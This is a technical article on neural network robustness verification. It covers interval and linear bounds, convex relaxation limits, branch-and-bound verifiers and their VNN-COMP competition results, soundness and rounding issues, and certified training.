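At ε = 0.6 both neurons are unstable, and the best slope for h₁ is 1/2, whereas CROWN's rule gives 1. Using the better slope raises the bound from −0.3 to −0.2, which is still too low to prove robustness. The network is robust at every radius below 0.75, but IBP can prove this only below 0.375, and linear bounds only below 0.5, whatever the slopes.

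### What the methods cost

For a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons, the number of multiplications grows roughly as follows.

| Method | Growth | L = 10, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | L n² | 10⁷ |
| CROWN | L² n³ | 10¹¹ |
| α-CROWN with 100 steps | 100 L² n³ | 10¹³ |

IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice. CROWN takes more because each backward pass carries a matrix of coefficients, with one row for every neuron whose bound it is computing. Its computation grows quadratically with depth because it starts a backward pass at each layer, and each pass goes through all the layers below. Both methods rely on matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly, and neither method's computation grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

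### The convex relaxation barrier

A relaxation can use two lower lines per neuron instead of one, since max(0, v) ≥ 0 and max(0, v) ≥ v are both true. Together with the upper line, they enclose a triangle. This is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, where convex means that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. A linear programming solver can handle all the triangles in a network at once. But in the two-neuron network at ε = 0.6, the triangles give a bound of −0.2, the same as the best slopes. At the input (0.6, −0.6), the triangles allow h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.7, although the network computes h₂ = 0.2 there.

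*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved that a large family of methods shares this limit. The family includes IBP, Fast-Lin, CROWN and every other method that relaxes each ReLU separately. It also includes dual methods, which search for the multipliers that give the highest lower bound, where any choice of multipliers gives a valid one. Even the dual of the original problem, in which the ReLUs are not relaxed, cannot give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation.

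A limit of this kind would matter little if the triangles were usually tight enough. To find out, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle relaxation exactly, which takes a separate linear program for each bound on each hidden neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives some of the results for MNIST digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The middle three columns are certified accuracies, and the last is empirical robust accuracy.

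| Training | ε | Fast linear bounds | Exact triangle relaxation | Complete verifier, one-hour limit | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.63% |
| Against attacks | 0.03 | 86.60% | 89.96% | 94.22% | 95.83% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 84.14% |
| With provable bounds | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

In the third row, the exact relaxation certifies about ten percentage points more images than the fast bounds do, but the complete verifier proved another 27 points robust within its time limit. The relaxation missed those images because it is imprecise. In the last row, where the network was trained to have provable bounds, even the fast method comes within four points of the exact answer.

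Salman and colleagues also compared the certified radius with the smallest perturbation that an attack found, using ten images per dataset and including some deeper convolutional networks. For MNIST networks with ordinary training or training against attacks, the smallest perturbation found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times. The attack can overestimate the true radius, which may account for some of the gap, and ten images is a small sample. The MNIST table is stronger evidence because it uses a complete verifier to measure how much the relaxation misses.

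### Relaxing several neurons together

The barrier applies to methods that look at each ReLU through its own input v alone. Consider the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1, which a network can compute with one ReLU:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The triangle gives max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, which makes the upper bound on the whole expression 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The triangle leaves out the fact that x₁ − x₂ can be large only when x₂ is small. Adding the constraint max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ lowers the bound to 1.

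*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops tighter constraints of this sort for single neurons. In its experiments, a fast algorithm with these constraints outperformed the strongest algorithm that the barrier allows. Other researchers relax groups of neurons jointly. Both approaches get past the barrier of Salman and colleagues, raising the possibility that a powerful enough relaxation would always be exact.

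Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that none is, and checked their proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. Their simplest example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The points (u₁, u₂) that this layer can produce form a triangle near the origin with two thin spikes, one ending at (2, 0) and the other at (0, 2). Any convex region that contains both ends also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which the layer never produces. A relaxation that works one layer at a time cannot exclude that point, even if it treats all the neurons in the layer jointly and perfectly. If the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but the value at (1, 1) is 0. Scaling the output weights scales this error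 by the same factor.

Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem either. For any fixed share of the layers below 100%, even 99%, there is a network for which the best relaxation spanning that share cannot give exact bounds. Mao and colleagues prove this by inserting many layers that copy their input between the two halves of a network like the one above, so that no group of layers relaxed together reaches from one half into the other. A complete verifier therefore needs something besides a convex relaxation. But nobody would train such a network, and the proof does not show how loose these relaxations are on ordinary ones.

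### Choosing a network that suits the bounds

So far the network has been fixed. But different networks can compute the same function, and the bounds may be tight for one and loose for another. Take the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ways to write it are

1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − max(0, x)).

On the interval [0, 2], IBP returns [−1, 2] for the version on the left and the exact range, [0, 1], for the version on the right. IBP is exact for the nested version because the outer ReLU sets negative values to 0.

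Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, extended this trick to every continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. For any tolerance δ > 0, they construct a ReLU network whose IBP limits are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box. The construction cuts the function into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds each slice out of small bumps on a grid. Clipping keeps each slice's output between 0 and δ/2, so the interval error within a slice cannot exceed δ/2. Only a few slices near the ends of the true range contribute any error.

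Two years later, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), by the same three researchers, seemed to prove the opposite. It considered three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in a different class from the others, and showed that no ReLU network has IBP proofs for all three at every radius below 1. At radius 1 the boxes around neighbouring points touch, so a network that is robust at all smaller radii must output exactly 0, the boundary between the classes, at both −1 and 1. But if a ReLU network has equal outputs at −1 and 1, its IBP bounds on some slightly smaller interval include that output. IBP therefore cannot rule out an output of 0 around the middle point at some radius just under 1.

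The two results are compatible. The 2019 construction can supply a network with proofs up to radius 0.99, while the theorem by Mirman and colleagues rules out only a single network with proofs at every radius up to the boundary between the classes. They offered their theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified accuracy (then about 60% on CIFAR-10) and ordinary accuracy (above 95%). This explanation seems doubtful because local robustness benchmarks use a fixed small radius and don't require proofs all the way to the boundary.

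Tighter relaxations allow exact bounds for more functions. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which piecewise linear functions have at least one network with exact bounds on every box. For functions of one input, IBP allows this for all those that only rise or only fall, but not for all convex ones. CROWN-style bounds and the triangle relaxation allow it for both kinds. With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation can't give exact bounds for the maximum function, whatever the network's width or depth. The proof takes a region around a point where x₁ = x₂, small enough that every ReLU that switches inside it does so exactly on that diagonal. In that region, the triangle bounds on any network for the maximum are at best as tight as those on x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), which are not exact.

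Mao and colleagues found that relaxing whole layers jointly removes this restriction, so every piecewise linear function can be expressed by a network whose bounds are exact on a given input set. Their proof is of little practical use because it adds a step that clips the output to the function's exact minimum and maximum, which are the values a verifier is meant to compute.

| Relaxation | On a given network | Best network for the function, small error allowed | Best network for the function, no error allowed |
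|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Can be arbitrarily loose | Exists for every continuous function | Fails for some convex functions of one input |
| Triangles | Can be arbitrarily loose | Exists for every continuous function | Fails for the maximum of two inputs |
| Whole layers jointly | Can be arbitrarily loose | Exists for every continuous function | Exists for every piecewise linear function on a given input set |

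The successes in the middle column rely on the 2019 construction, whose grid must be fine in every input dimension, so the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even two grid positions per pixel of an MNIST digit make about 10²³⁶ grid points. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that no efficient general construction exists, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. If someone could quickly convert any network into an equivalent one with tight intervals, a single run of IBP on the new network would give the range of the old one, and estimating that range is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. They conclude that building a provably robust network is hard even when starting from a robust one.

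### What this means for deep networks

Fast bounds get looser with depth when a network's weights were not chosen to make verification easier. Salman and colleagues point out that each layer's bounds depend on those for earlier layers, so a loose bound early on loosens all later ones. They expect this to be a particular problem for very deep networks.

Yet tight intervals require some depth. Mirman and colleagues studied points spaced two units apart on a line, with required outputs that alternate between 1 and −1. A network with one hidden layer can classify any number of them robustly, at every radius below 1. But IBP cannot prove any such network robust on nine or more of the points at radius 0.5, or on 25 or more at radius 0.1. It can do so for deeper networks, because a second ReLU can clip the excess the first layer leaves, as in the nested formula above.

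So none of these theorems sets a maximum depth for tight bounds. A hundred-layer network could have them if its weights kept the intervals narrow or clipped them often enough. Wang and colleagues' result means that no efficient procedure can produce such a network for every function, but it leaves open whether training can produce one for the functions people care about, such as recognizing objects in photographs.

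For an existing deep network, a verifier can recover the lost precision by splitting the input set or fixing the states of unstable neurons, but the computation required can be exponential. Mao and colleagues proved that the bounds become exact with enough splits. They also proved that joint relaxations never need splitting into more parts than single-neuron ones in the worst case, and sometimes need exponentially fewer.

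## What exact verifiers have proved, from 2017 to 2026

The leading complete verifiers use branch and bound to recover the precision that fast bounds lose. They compute a bound on the output, split the problem in two if the bound is too weak, and repeat until they have proved every case or found a counterexample. Researchers have run verifiers against each other every year since 2020, so there are good records of what this method can verify in practice.

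### Branch and bound, step by step

Take the two-neuron network again, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, on the box of radius 0.6 around (1, 0). Both neurons are unstable. The true minimum of y is 0.3, but no choice of slopes proves more than y ≥ −0.2. Branch and bound settles the question with one split:

1. Bound y over the whole box. CROWN gives −0.3, which leaves the question open.
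2. Choose an unstable neuron. One common rule looks for the neuron whose relaxation contributes the largest constant error to the bound. For h₂, CROWN uses the upper line 0.5(x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 0.6, whose constant of 0.6 lowers the bound on y. For h₁ it uses a lower line through the origin, which has no constant. The rule therefore picks h₂.
3. Split the problem into a case where h₂ is inactive and a case where it is active.
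4. Bound each case. If h₂ is inactive, y = h₁ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. If h₂ is active, the inequality h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ gives y ≥ 2x₂ + 1.5, which is at least 0.3.
5. Prune every case with a positive bound. Here that removes both, and the proof is complete.

If a case still had a negative bound, the verifier would return to step 2 and split it again. It can also discard a case whose constraints contradict each other, since no input satisfies them all. Most verifiers also run attacks, which can end the search early by finding a counterexample.

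A verifier can split the input box instead of a neuron. This works well when the network has few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five, so halving the range of each input produces only 32 smaller boxes. A CIFAR image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of one hardly changes the bounds, so verifiers usually split on neurons for image classifiers.

### How β-CROWN handles a split

Suppose the verifier had split on h₁ instead. When h₁ is inactive, y = 0.5 − h₂, and the upper line for h₂ gives

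y ≥ −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.4.

Over the whole box, the right side has a minimum of −0.7, at the corner (1.6, −0.6). This bound is weak because it ignores the constraint that defines the case, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The corner violates that constraint, so h₁ is active there.

A linear programming solver could enforce the constraint, but calling one for each of thousands or millions of cases is slow. β-CROWN uses a multiplier instead. Since x₁ + x₂ is never positive in this case, adding β(x₁ + x₂) for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the right side, so the inequality remains true. With β = 0.5 it becomes

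y ≥ x₂ + 0.4,

and the minimum over the box rises from −0.7 to −0.2.

Deeper in the network, the input of a split neuron is not a linear function of x, so β-CROWN adds the multiplier term when its backward pass reaches that neuron's layer and carries it back toward the input with the other terms. Each split neuron has its own β, and gradient ascent adjusts all the multipliers together with the slopes of the lower lines. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so gradient ascent can stop at any time. The calculation consists of matrix operations, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once.

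### Cutting planes and clipping

A bound of −0.2 is still too weak. One way to improve on β-CROWN is to add cutting planes, which are extra constraints that every real counterexample must satisfy but the relaxation may violate. GCP-CROWN can take them from a solver for mixed integer programs, which are optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. BICCOS derives them from cases the verifier has already closed. Say it has proved that no counterexample has neurons 3 and 12 active and neuron 7 inactive. Write z = 1 for an active neuron and z = 0 for an inactive one. Every counterexample then satisfies

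z₃ + z₁₂ + (1 − z₇) ≤ 2,

and the verifier can use this constraint in all remaining cases. BICCOS also tries to drop neurons from the combination, because a shorter one rules out more cases.

The bound is also weak because the line for h₂ came from its range over the full box, −1.2 to 1.2. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) says that existing verifiers compute the ranges of hidden neurons only once, at the start, because updating them after every split takes too much computation. It proposes two updates that take less. One of them, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to fit the constraints. In the case where h₁ is inactive, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ −0.6 imply x₁ ≤ 0.6, and likewise x₂ ≤ −0.4. On the smaller box, the input of h₂ is at most 0.2 instead of 1.2, so y is at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which verifies this case.

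Complete clipping keeps the box and finds each neuron's exact limits under one constraint at a time. This requires finding the best value of a single multiplier, which takes little more than sorting a list. Zhou and colleagues compared their procedure with Gurobi, a commercial solver that they stopped after ten iterations. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and clipping took 0.0028 seconds, for bounds of similar accuracy.

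Clipping can also discard inputs for which a bound already proves the specification, even if that bound fails on the whole box. On the original box, CROWN proves y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.4, so the specification holds wherever the right side is positive. The remaining inputs fit in a box with one twelfth of the original area. A second run of CROWN on that box gives y ≥ 0.15, which completes the proof without any split.

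The table shows how many specifications Zhou and colleagues proved on four image benchmarks as they added these techniques. The last column gives an upper limit on how many could be proved.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS cuts | With cuts and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL22 | 20 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, residual networks | 60 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
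| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

The techniques nearly finish OVAL22, but on CIFAR-100 they close only a quarter of the gap.

Examining fewer subproblems does not always save time. On ACAS Xu, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. On a set of networks for computer systems, it halved the number of subproblems but increased the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, because each subproblem took longer. The largest benefit came on long runs. With complete clipping, the verifier took 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable, a task it had not finished after three days without clipping.

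### The annual competition

A team led by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign combines these methods in a verifier called α,β-CROWN. The verifier has won the last three editions of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which began in 2020.

Each question in the competition, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. The volunteer who proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which under the rules should add up to no more than six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. The organizers then rescale the points so that every benchmark counts equally, however many instances it has.

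Each team chooses one of three modest rented cloud machines of equal cost. Most choose the one with 32 virtual processors and a single A10G graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The same three machines were offered in 2025 and 2026. α,β-CROWN ran on the same type of machine in both years, so faster hardware cannot explain changes in its results. However, at least one other tool, PyRAT, moved from a machine without a graphics processor to a machine with one.

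In 2026, the regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the teams had voted for. Ladner and colleagues report that it had 3,373 instances, with an average time limit of about 141 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a verifier written by an AI system, solved 3,108. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, solved 2,679.

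That 94% depends on the mix of instances. Almost a third of them come from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's rate is 91%. Of the 209 instances it failed to solve, 205 come from seven benchmarks of image classification and object detection.

One entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of what branch and bound contributes. This deliberately minimal tool runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits a problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but produced only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982, and none on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. Some of this gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

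### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have been a standard test since before the competition began. The benchmark consists of ten properties, four checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. In 2017, some instances took days to check, and some runs never finished.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, proving 139 specifications and refuting 47. PyRAT solved each of the first 45 instances, which were easier, in less than three seconds. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools also solved the full set in 2025. Two of those, NeuralSAT and nnenum, missed a few instances in 2026.

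Hardware, bounding methods and splitting strategies all changed after 2017, and no experiment separates their effects. Developers have also had years to adapt their tools to these particular questions. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) tested each verifier as supplied, the way a user would run it. No verifier was best across all 79 image classifiers, and the top tools often solved different instances. The study predates the current tools, but competition results still show what a verifier can do when its developers have prepared for the benchmark.

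ACAS Xu also suits input splitting, because its networks have only five inputs. The benchmark shows that exact verification of a small controller over wide ranges of positions and speeds, once a research problem, is now routine. These results give little reason to expect the same speedup for image classifiers.

### Image classifiers and other harder benchmarks

The table shows how many instances α,β-CROWN solved on benchmarks that appeared under the same name in both years, with proofs and counterexamples in brackets.

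| Benchmark | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 129 of 200 (100 + 29) | 160 of 200 (127 + 33) |
| TinyImageNet | 175 of 200 (137 + 38) | 177 of 200 (139 + 38) |
| VGG-16 | 18 of 18 (17 + 1) | 18 of 18 (18 + 0) |
| Vision transformers | 125 of 200 (125 + 0) | 123 of 200 (123 + 0) |
| YOLO object detector | 61 of 72 (61 + 0) | 66 of 72 (66 + 0) |
| Power grid | 63 of 69 (58 + 5) | 68 of 69 (62 + 6) |
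| Traffic signs | 43 of 45 (0 + 43) | 36 of 45 (0 + 36) |

The 2026 rates were 80% for CIFAR-100, 88.5% for TinyImageNet, 100% for VGG-16 and 61.5% for vision transformers. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers have 17 to 19 convolutional layers, and the larger CIFAR-100 network is almost identical to ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. Complete verifiers can therefore handle some networks that most people would call deep, as long as the perturbations are small. On the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly +1 or −1, no tool proved any specification in either year.

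Much of the jump on CIFAR-100 may reflect luck rather than progress. The networks stayed the same, but the instances seem to have changed between 2025 and 2026. On a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts, for example, the best tools solved all 62 instances in both years, but 23 had counterexamples in 2025 and only 17 in 2026. A new draw of 200 images can easily change a solve rate by several percentage points.

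NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, serves as a control because both competition reports list the same version of its code. Its total rose from 112 to 137 on CIFAR-100 and fell from 153 to 136 on TinyImageNet. If the listing is correct, these changes came from the questions or the running conditions, and they are about as large as α,β-CROWN's gain of 31 instances on CIFAR-100. The remaining differences are small, and there was no progress on vision transformers. One year is too short to establish a trend, and the organizers would like to add benchmarks designed for comparing years.

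### Large networks with few inputs

Parameter count is as poor a predictor of difficulty in the competition as it was for the MNIST classifiers. The next table gives the largest network in each benchmark and the number of inputs that the specifications allow to vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
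| cGAN | 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The three largest networks have the highest solve rates, and the smallest has the lowest. VGG-16 has only 18 instances, with a total time limit of six hours, or 20 minutes each on average. In some of them, only one randomly chosen pixel may change, so the allowed inputs form a small box with at most three dimensions, one for each colour value of that pixel.

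The cGAN networks generate a camera picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the picture. The picture has thousands of pixels but depends on only five numbers, the requested distance and four that control the surroundings, and the verifier can split their ranges. The TLLVerifyBench networks have two inputs. Most of their weights are zero because the proposer rewrote a special architecture as ordinary layers so that more tools could read it.

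Even so, one graphics processor was enough to compute useful bounds for these networks, and a controller may have only five inputs. But nobody has shown in this competition that a verifier can routinely certify a network the size of VGG-16 when every pixel may change, and 18 instances would be too few to establish a success rate.

### How proposers choose the questions

Solve rates also differ from certified accuracy because proposers rarely use a random sample of test images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that CROWN could verify by itself, which makes the benchmark harder than the test set. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total for CIFAR-100, to catch verifiers that report false proofs. For the vision transformers, they removed the images that a CROWN-like method could verify and those for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found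 a counterexample. A solve rate of 61.5% on the remaining images therefore doesn't measure the share of all images that the verifier could settle.

Some benchmark proposers look for hard cases. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, and Challenging Certified Training includes instances on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. Other benchmarks are easy. SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 malware classification instances without splitting any of them.

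Benchmarks can also use much smaller perturbations than their names suggest. MetaRoom tests whether a classifier still recognizes an object in a room after the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 MetaRoom instances, but the camera movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers. The team has therefore had a large influence on which networks and specifications count as the frontier. This need not favour their tool, since they removed the images that their basic method could prove.

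### False proofs

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is usually one word from a program with many thousands of lines of code. If two tools disagree, the organizers check the counterexample, so a false proof earns full points if nobody finds a counterexample.

The 2026 results include many known errors. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples, 86 of them on safeNLP, and nnenum gave 58. A newcomer, Agate, gave 955, and its author attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made one error, on SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples placed where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists of networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with known answers and up to 100 variables. α,β-CROWN and three other tools solved all 100 instances,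 although 3-SAT problems are the source of the worst-case difficulty.

Verifiers can claim far more than they have proved when a benchmark contains few known counterexamples. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports in a footnote that the competition version of Marabou, another well-known verifier, was unsound on the vision transformers. Marabou passed the problem to the solver Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected. The α,β-CROWN team noticed the error.

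In 2026, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the next-best tool reported 123. Ladner and colleagues do not explain ACT's result, and they warn that this benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers because its proposers removed most instances with counterexamples. ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its vision-transformer result may be correct, but 123 is the safer figure until someone checks that result independently.

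### Rounding errors

An answer can also depend on how a computer rounds numbers. In 2025, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, while α,β-CROWN submitted 29 counterexamples. Those numbers add up to 219, so their results must have conflicted on at least 19 instances, yet the main scoring rule gave both tools full points. When the organizers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, 19 of NNV's proofs were counted as errors. Kaulen and colleagues had found that the same counterexample could violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another.

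The organizers tightened the check in 2026 by requiring a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed set. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. These rules make the scoring reproducible but do not determine which answer is right for inputs so close to the boundary.

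Most verifiers ignore the rounding that occurs when a network runs in floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x/(1 + |x|), a function some networks use in place of the sigmoid because it takes less computation. In real arithmetic the function always increases with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A proof in real arithmetic that the function never decreases would therefore not hold for the program.

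One remedy is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and an incorrect one on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Proofs about the exact code are therefore possible only for networks far smaller than those in the competition.

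A verifier can also account for rounding in its bounds. PyRAT's developers say it does this when run on an ordinary processor. If a verifier ignores rounding, a proof that y is at least 0.3 would probably still hold, but rounding errors could invalidate a proof that y is at least 10⁻⁷.

### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers could also output a certificate for a separate program to check. For branch and bound, the certificate could list all the splits and, for each final case, the slopes and multipliers that gave a positive bound. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every possibility and recompute each bound, if necessary in exact arithmetic. It would not have to search, because any valid slopes and multipliers give a valid bound, so it could be much shorter than the verifier and easier to inspect for bugs.

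Several groups are working on verifiers that generate proofs, and the competition's organizers say that requiring such proofs is a long-term goal. So far, they require evidence only for counterexamples. Their 2026 count of 1,982 proofs by α,β-CROWN therefore still depends on trusting the tool's code, on the failure of twelve other tools to find valid counterexamples, and on the few benchmarks with known answers.

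Certificates may also become very large. The quadrotor proof had 1.1 billion subproblems, and at one kilobyte each, a record of them would fill more than a terabyte. Better bounds and cuts would shorten such a proof by closing subproblems earlier. But if NP and coNP differ, the certificates for some true specifications would be too long to check, no matter how good the verifier is.

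## Experiments in training networks to be verifiable

Teams in the competition cannot change the networks they verify. Certified training does change the network, optimizing its weights both for correct answers and for bounds that a verifier can use. Tjeng and colleagues' verification times for digit classifiers showed how much difference this can make.

### The worst-case loss and its upper bound

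Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. For a classifier with two classes, the usual loss is

log(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the margin of the correct class over the other. The loss is close to zero when the margin is large, and it grows as the margin becomes negative.

Ordinary training computes this loss at the example itself. A network that has to be robust at radius ε needs a low worst-case loss, which is the highest loss anywhere in the box X around the example:

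max over x′ in X of loss(f(x′)).

Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, and training would have to repeat the computation for every image whenever the weights change. Adversarial training therefore uses the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, which may be lower than the true maximum. Certified training calculates the loss from lower bounds on the margins, usually computed with IBP, so the result is never lower than the true maximum.

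In the two-neuron network from earlier, h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1), and the output y can be treated as the margin. At ε = 0.4, the margin is 1.5 at the example (1, 0) and 0.7 at the worst point of the box, but IBP proves only a lower bound of −0.1. The losses for these three values are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.74. If training changes the constant in h₂ from −1 to −1.8, the neuron stays inactive on the whole box, and IBP returns the exact minimum, which is still 0.7. The network is no more robust at this example than before, but the IBP loss has fallen from 0.74 to 0.40 because the bound has become exact.

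The change also alters the network's output elsewhere. At (2, −1), the output went from −0.5 (class B) to 0.3 (class A). If the examples near that point belong to class B, the network has become easier to verify but less accurate.

### Raising ε gradually and mixing two losses

IBP gives very wide intervals for a network with random initial weights, so training on the full box from the start tends to be unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how Gowal and colleagues dealt with this when they introduced the method. They raised ε to its final value over hundreds of passes through the training data. Meanwhile, they shifted the weight from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss by lowering κ from 1 to 0 in

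κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (IBP loss).

Some procedures also start with a few warm-up passes that use only the ordinary loss. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by choosing initial weights that make the intervals grow at a constant rate from layer to layer.

Networks trained only on the IBP loss are easy to verify but not very accurate. Later methods therefore mix in adversarial training. SABR, from 2023, runs IBP on a smaller box placed around the worst input that an attack finds. MTL-IBP, from 2024, uses a weighted average:

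α × (IBP loss) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack).

Setting α to 1 gives pure IBP training, and setting it to 0 gives adversarial training. For values in between, the mixed loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low loss does not prove that the network is robust. This is not a problem, because the guarantee comes from a complete verifier that checks the network after training.

The best value of α can be very small. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 in a similar mixture on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α decreased, the standard accuracy (the share of unaltered images classified correctly) and the empirical robust accuracy rose steadily. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but dropped sharply once the IBP loss had too little weight.

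### Why looser bounds often train better networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds can be worse for training, even though they certify more images on a given network. They trained the same MNIST network with different bounds at ε = 0.3. They measured the tightness of each bound on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, so a higher number means tighter bounds.

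| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (linear formulas, but intervals for unstable neurons) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| IBP for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Training with the loosest bounds gave the best network. The problem with tighter bounds must lie in the search for good weights, because networks suited to them do exist. The bounds from hBox are always at least as tight as those from IBP, so hBox would certify at least as many images on the best network that IBP training could ever find. Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimizer, the tighter of two such methods would never do worse.

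They identify two causes. The first is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Suppose a neuron's input v ranges from −1 to u, and its output is max(0, v). CROWN uses v as the lower bound on the output if u is above 1, and 0 otherwise. When a small weight change moves u from 1.01 to 0.99, the lowest output CROWN allows jumps from −1 to 0, while IBP's lower bound stays at 0. Training follows the slope of the loss, and the slope on one side of a jump gives no information about the other side.

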